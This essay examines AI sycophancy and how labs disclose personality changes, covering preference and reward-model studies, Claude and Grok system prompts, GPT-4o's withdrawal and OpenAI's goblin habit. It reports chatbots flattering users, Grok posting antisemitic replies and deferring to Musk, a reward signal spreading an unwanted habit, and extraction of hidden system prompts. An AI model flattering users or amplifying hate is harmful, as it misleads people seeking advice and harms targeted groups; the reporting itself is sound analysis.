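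Real preferences are more varied. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers graded answers from three collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. In another collection, recruited annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points. Of the three, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI may have been relying on feedback that is especially risky for personal advice.

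Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models reproduce such preferences. For each question on which a user held a mistaken view, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger sets of candidates, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Stronger training on human preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy where corrections earn a higher reward, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its primary signal had been restraining it.

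The strongest evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy is in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy in three ways after each stage of training, using three openly documented models of three to eight billion parameters. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the increase in social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, came earlier, when developers trained the models on example answers. Rates rose from 41–53% to 75–84% at that stage and changed by four points or less during preference training.

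These results conflict on one point with those of Yao and colleagues, who found that right after pretraining, models rarely dropped an answer when someone objected to it. Yang and colleagues found that models did this most often at that stage, at rates of 59–78%. One team tested this with single-letter answers, the other with written replies to increasingly forceful rebuttals.

The models in Yang's study learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, not from their own users' ongoing clicks, so the finding does not rule out OpenAI's explanation, but it is a reason to look more closely at the rest of the update. Each GPT-4o update involved new training on example answers as well as on rewards. OpenAI listed "fresher data" among the April changes but did not say what the data were or at which stage it used them.

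The intended change in personality could have contributed too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth had error rates 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a belief. If the personality change affected GPT-4o similarly, the testers who worried about its tone in April may have noticed an early sign of the sycophancy, which nobody had flagged.

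## What companies disclosed about later personality changes

Three weeks after OpenAI's second explanation, Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and published the system prompt for its chat apps. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared the prompt to a warning sign, which hints that somebody once did something extremely stupid. He thought one could often read a system prompt as a list of what the model "used to do" before the company told it to stop.

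In the last paragraph of its instructions, Anthropic told Claude never to open an answer by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or profound. Willison connected this with ChatGPT's recent trouble with sycophancy. Anthropic also told Claude to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, since users make errors too. The ban covers only the start of an answer, so a model could follow it and still praise a bad plan later in the same answer.

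Willison's way of reading prompts works better for bans on particular phrases than for some other instructions. When Anthropic told Claude to refuse to help with weapons even if people seemed to have a good reason, Willison interpreted the instruction as an attempt to anticipate attackers. Anthropic may have added the ban on praise as a similar precaution after seeing OpenAI's difficulties.

Deleted instructions are no easier to interpret. Anthropic had dropped one line telling Claude to count letters one at a time and another telling it to watch for altered versions of familiar puzzles. Willison found that Claude Sonnet 4 could now count the Rs in "strawberry" without the first line, but it still failed an altered riddle even with the second restored. The model apparently no longer needed the first instruction, and the second may not have worked.

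Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had left out the instructions for Claude's tools. Pliny had already extracted a fuller copy, in which the text about web search alone ran to 6,471 tokens. Much of that text covered when to search and how to avoid copying from sources, so it had little to do with personality. But the fuller copy showed that the published prompt was only part of what the model received.

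### Grok's prompts in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI also published system prompts on GitHub. In early July 2025 its chatbot Grok began posting some antisemitic replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". On 10 July Willison guessed that the cause was two lines in the published prompt, which instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. He left the guess in place, with later corrections, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* (Willison, 2026).

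Two days later the Grok account posted an explanation, which Willison quoted. The account described "multiple ablations", tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three different lines. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The account said these lines had made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce the leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

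The instruction about tone closely resembles ChatGPT's old instruction to match the user's vibe. That instruction had coincided with only milder complaints before the April update, so the effect of such an instruction probably depends on the model. In a comment that Willison added to his first post, Ian Bicking called it credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small change of wording could not push other companies' models into racism.

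xAI's diagnosis has better support than McLaughlin's remark about GPT-4o, since the company said it had tested the lines it blamed. But the passage Willison quoted has no results from those tests, and an experiment on the prompt cannot explain why the model was so easy to push.

Willison also noticed that the blamed text did not appear in any version of the prompts xAI had published, so anyone who searched the repository for the cause, as he had, was reading the wrong instructions. He urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

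Grok 4, which xAI released the same week, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when users asked for its own on a controversial subject. This fault did not come from any line in its prompt. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". In another user's test, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it wrote a long comparison with a table.

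Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and search instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok turned to Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change on GitHub, where the public could read it.

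### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. It stated the withdrawal in its release notes but gave no notice period, so users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

Many Reddit users were very unhappy. Willison quoted one who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt their work. He wrote that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users used it in an "incomprehensibly large" variety of ways. He used it mainly for research, coding help and drawings of pelicans, and admitted he would not know how to test for emotional nuance. He also expected experienced users to dislike the way GPT-5 chose a model for each question, because it made answers less predictable.

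Willison also passed on a concern from Casey Fiesler, a professor who had discussed the change on TikTok. OpenAI had recently acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it planned to make ChatGPT more careful with important personal decisions. Fiesler agreed with the plan but worried that people who already relied on the model for such advice could suffer a loss if OpenAI took it away without warning.

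On 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. He promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. OpenAI says it announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. The retirement did not affect the API. In May the company gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

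### Claude's constitution

In November 2025 Richard Weiss was extracting the system prompt of the new Claude Opus 4.5 when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". Language models often invent such passages, so he regenerated the response ten times. The wording stayed the same apart from one dropped parenthetical. The full document was about 14,000 tokens long and described Anthropic's mission and the values the company wanted Claude to have.

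Willison saw the document but did not write about it until Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed at the start of December that it was real. She wrote that the company had trained Claude on it, that most extracted copies were "pretty faithful", and that Anthropic intended to release the full version soon. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026 under the name "constitution" and allowed anyone to reuse the text. The published version was more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the Opus 4.5 system prompt.

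For about two months, a user who read all of Claude's published prompt was missing a much longer text that had shaped its character. The constitution gives readers a standard for judging Claude, much as Lambert wanted from a model spec, but they can't learn from it how closely the trained model meets that standard.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which has fairly specific release notes. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, an issue closely related to sycophancy.

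### OpenAI's release notes after May 2025

OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its *Model Release Notes* describe changes of manner more often than they did before the April episode:

| Date of entry | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | Rollback of an o4-mini update meant to improve the length of answers | Automated monitoring found more content flags |
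| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant recognizes distress better and points people to crisis services | To support people in distress, with guidance from mental health experts |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is more conversational and better at adapting its tone | To make exchanges smoother and more natural |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant is "more measured and grounded in tone" | To improve style and quality |
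| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats and dead ends | User feedback |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant writes fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers | To improve style and quality |

Some of these entries are much better than the note on the faulty April 2025 update. A user who reads that OpenAI has reduced teasers can look for them in the next few answers. In the note on o4-mini, OpenAI explains why it withdrew an update, although the page has no entry announcing that update.

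None of the seven entries lists a known limitation in the model's behavior. After May 2025, OpenAI listed limitations in only two entries, both from June of that year. In one, it warned that an upgraded voice mode might produce odd changes of pitch or sounds resembling advertisements. In the other, it listed features that did not yet work in o3-pro.

The January 2026 entry, titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", does not include the prompt. The phrase "adapting its tone contextually" sounds a little like the instruction OpenAI had removed the previous April, but readers could not tell how close the two were without the text. Nineteen days later, OpenAI made the same model more measured. It may have been correcting the January change, but it did not say so.

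The most candid entry, from 4 February 2026, is about how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. OpenAI wrote that it had shortened the default time on 10 January because users preferred faster responses. It said it had also unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting, which it had now restored. However, OpenAI published this explanation more than three weeks after the first change.

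OpenAI also gave no measurements for the changes in tone. In the March entry on GPT-5.3 Instant, it wrote that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks", which its experience with GPT-4o supports. In October it said, without giving figures, that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the entry for GPT-6 Astra, a major launch, covers the model's abilities and a new system for monitoring its work, but not its tone.

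Developers could not be sure they were seeing all of a model's instructions. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through the API, even when he supplied his own system prompt. Another user extracted what appeared to be a hidden prompt that also set the default level of detail to three out of ten. Willison could not confirm the wording and asked OpenAI to document whatever it was adding.

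### How OpenAI traced a habit to a reward signal

On 28 April 2026 Willison (2026) posted, without comment, an instruction that OpenAI had written for GPT-5.5 in its coding agent Codex. The model was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the text was public because OpenAI had posted the code for Codex's command-line version on GitHub. OpenAI explained the instruction on 29 April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

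OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. They found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but did not think this alarming. The mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation led to Nerdy, a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

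Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI thought this explained part of the habit. The company then compared training answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the habit over into its other answers. Reusing the model's answers as training examples could strengthen the habit further, and OpenAI found many mentions of creatures in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5.

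OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, so OpenAI added the instruction in Codex for that model. As in April 2025, OpenAI used a line in a prompt to compensate for a fault in training. This time it had much better evidence for its diagnosis, because it had measured the habit, found the reward that favored it and tracked its spread.

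OpenAI had promised a choice of personalities in its first statement on sycophancy, and this remedy helped to produce another unwanted trait. Outsiders could guess from the Codex instruction that GPT-5.5 talked about goblins too much, but nothing in it linked this to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's model release notes for those months do not mention the creatures or the end of Nerdy.

### Measurements of sycophancy and related behavior

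System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, are a more natural place for figures than release notes. In November 2025 Willison read OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 and found it "somewhat frustrating". It gave scores on internal tests called Production Benchmarks but hardly any detail about what the tests contained. Two new categories, "mental health" and "emotional reliance", covered conversations in which users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. They measured whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid, but did not cover ordinary flattery.

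On 3 May 2026 Willison quoted, again without comment, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which measured sycophancy in real conversations. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept those from about 639,000 distinct users. They used an automatic classifier to find roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

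Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade these conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are far higher than the 0.076% rate of severe cases in *Who's in Charge?*, partly because Anthropic counted milder behavior and looked only at people seeking advice.

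Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the guidance conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of all guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone find romantic intent in ordinary friendliness. People also pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

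Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations for training its next models. Claude produced two answers for each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. To test the result, the researchers took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback buttons, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which made it harder for the model to stop being sycophantic.

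In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic did not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else had changed between the models. Readers cannot compare the test results with the original 25%, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for the test.

The study also used a Claude model to grade Claude's answers, and the grader may share some of their faults. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. Even so, Anthropic disclosed how often it found the problem, in what circumstances, and what it did about it.

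### Willison's change log for Claude

A year after the GPT-4o episode, Willison wrote that Anthropic was still the only major AI lab that published the system prompts for its chat products. Anthropic also kept the old versions, and in April 2026 Willison turned the archive into a series of files that anyone could compare line by line. He used them to list the differences between the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had deleted an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and he presumed that the new model no longer overused them.

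In September, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 added the same instruction. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) described it as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. Fable and Opus are separate lines of models, so Willison may have been right about Opus 4.7, but the company had evidently not removed the habit from all its models.

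Anthropic had also removed the published guidance on when Claude could end an abusive conversation. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules. According to its reply, these came from separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds for particular features. Willison concluded that "crucial portions of the system prompt" were still unpublished. His evidence was the model's own account, and in 2025 he had called asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea". The account is plausible, though, because the previous prompt had mentioned the tool for ending conversations and Pliny's copy of the Claude 4 prompt had contained similar blocks.

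The comparison also showed that the published prompt no longer included rules meant to discourage dependence on Claude, such as not thanking people for reaching out and not inviting them to keep talking. The two prompts don't show whether Anthropic abandoned these rules, moved them into one of the unpublished blocks, or decided that Fable 5.1 behaved as intended without them.

Willison had Fable 5.1 build a system that checks Anthropic's pages once a day, records each change and publishes a short summary. He chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to write the summaries, partly because it was cheap, but mainly because he did not trust Claude to summarize its own system prompts.
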